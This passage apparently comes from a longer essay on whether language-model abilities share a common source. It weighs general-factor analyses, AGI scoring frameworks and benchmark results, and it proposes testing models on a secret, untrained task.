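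Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that scores on different tests will correlate if each test draws on a different sample of many small abilities and the samples overlap. A general factor would then appear even if there were no general ability. The factor therefore doesn't prove that intelligence has a simple core, because a mind made of Hanson's million little pieces could produce it too.

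For language models, though, there is direct evidence that different abilities share a source, because people can read the training program. With more text and computing power, the same few hundred lines of code make a model better at French, chemistry and law together, whereas programmers had to improve each part of the office suite separately. This supports the view that a short program can produce many abilities, and it is the best answer to Pinker's comparison with driving.

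Language models' abilities may rise together because the models get bigger, and the modest hardware in the basement scenario can't supply that scale. They may also rise together because the training text covers every subject, in which case the breadth comes from the people who wrote the text. Byrnes's undiscovered method would use far less computing power and wouldn't imitate human writing, so the general factor in language models gives no reason to expect the method's abilities to rise together.

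### Uneven abilities

A general factor can also coexist with very uneven abilities, because it reflects only how models differ from one another. Suppose three models score 90, 94 and 98 percent on a law exam, and 2, 4 and 6 percent on a test of planning household repairs. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation in them, but all three models are excellent at law and very bad at planning repairs. Researchers have to compare AI with people to find gaps of this kind.

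*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten areas of ability, drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence and worth ten points each. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

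That profile is better evidence against a common source of these abilities than the general factor is for one. Over two years, the same series of models reached full marks in mathematics without improving in long-term memory. The total of 57 also depends heavily on how much each ability counts. Someone who thinks a mind is badly crippled if it can't remember last week would give memory far more than a tenth of the marks. However, the profile is more than a year old, and newer models may have improved in some of the weak areas.

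In March 2026, models that could write software and answer difficult science questions still failed almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which people can solve. By September, the best model scored well over half marks. The weakness was therefore not a permanent feature of machine intelligence, though the idea of strange intelligence might suggest it would be.

Weaker evidence suggests that different abilities are becoming less correlated. Krakauer found that the main factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released in the year after March 2023, but only 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. But the first group had eight models and the second only four, and he says the later figure is too uncertain to confirm a second factor. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still had one dominant factor.

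Krakauer also looked at what remained after removing the main factor from 19 models' scores. Models that were unusually good at competition mathematics for their overall level tended to be good at hard science questions too, and the same was true of simple arithmetic problems and short programming exercises. Correlations between these two groups were mostly negative, but much of this is a product of the method. When five tests depend about equally on the main factor, removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to roughly zero, so a high score on one forces others to be low. This alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, and his was −0.24. The grouping may still be real, but the negative average isn't evidence that getting better at one group of tasks makes a model worse at the other.

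Creativity may be partly separate from reasoning. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative fields and found one factor that accounted for 81.5 percent of the variation. After a correction for reasoning ability, the figure was still 76.8 percent. But this correction doesn't remove everything else that newer and larger models have in common, so the remaining factor might still partly reflect a model's size or date.

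None of these studies shows what happens to an ability that developers ignore. If it improves anyway as models get better at other things, the abilities probably have a common source. If it improves only when somebody works on it, Pinker's account of driving applies to AI more widely. Zhu's predictions come close to such a test, since scores on eleven benchmarks were a good guide to the score on the twelfth. But developers could see all twelve, so the result can't show whether the models learn everything or their developers work on every ability. A better experiment would test successive models on an unpublished task that nobody had trained them for, and keep the task secret throughout.
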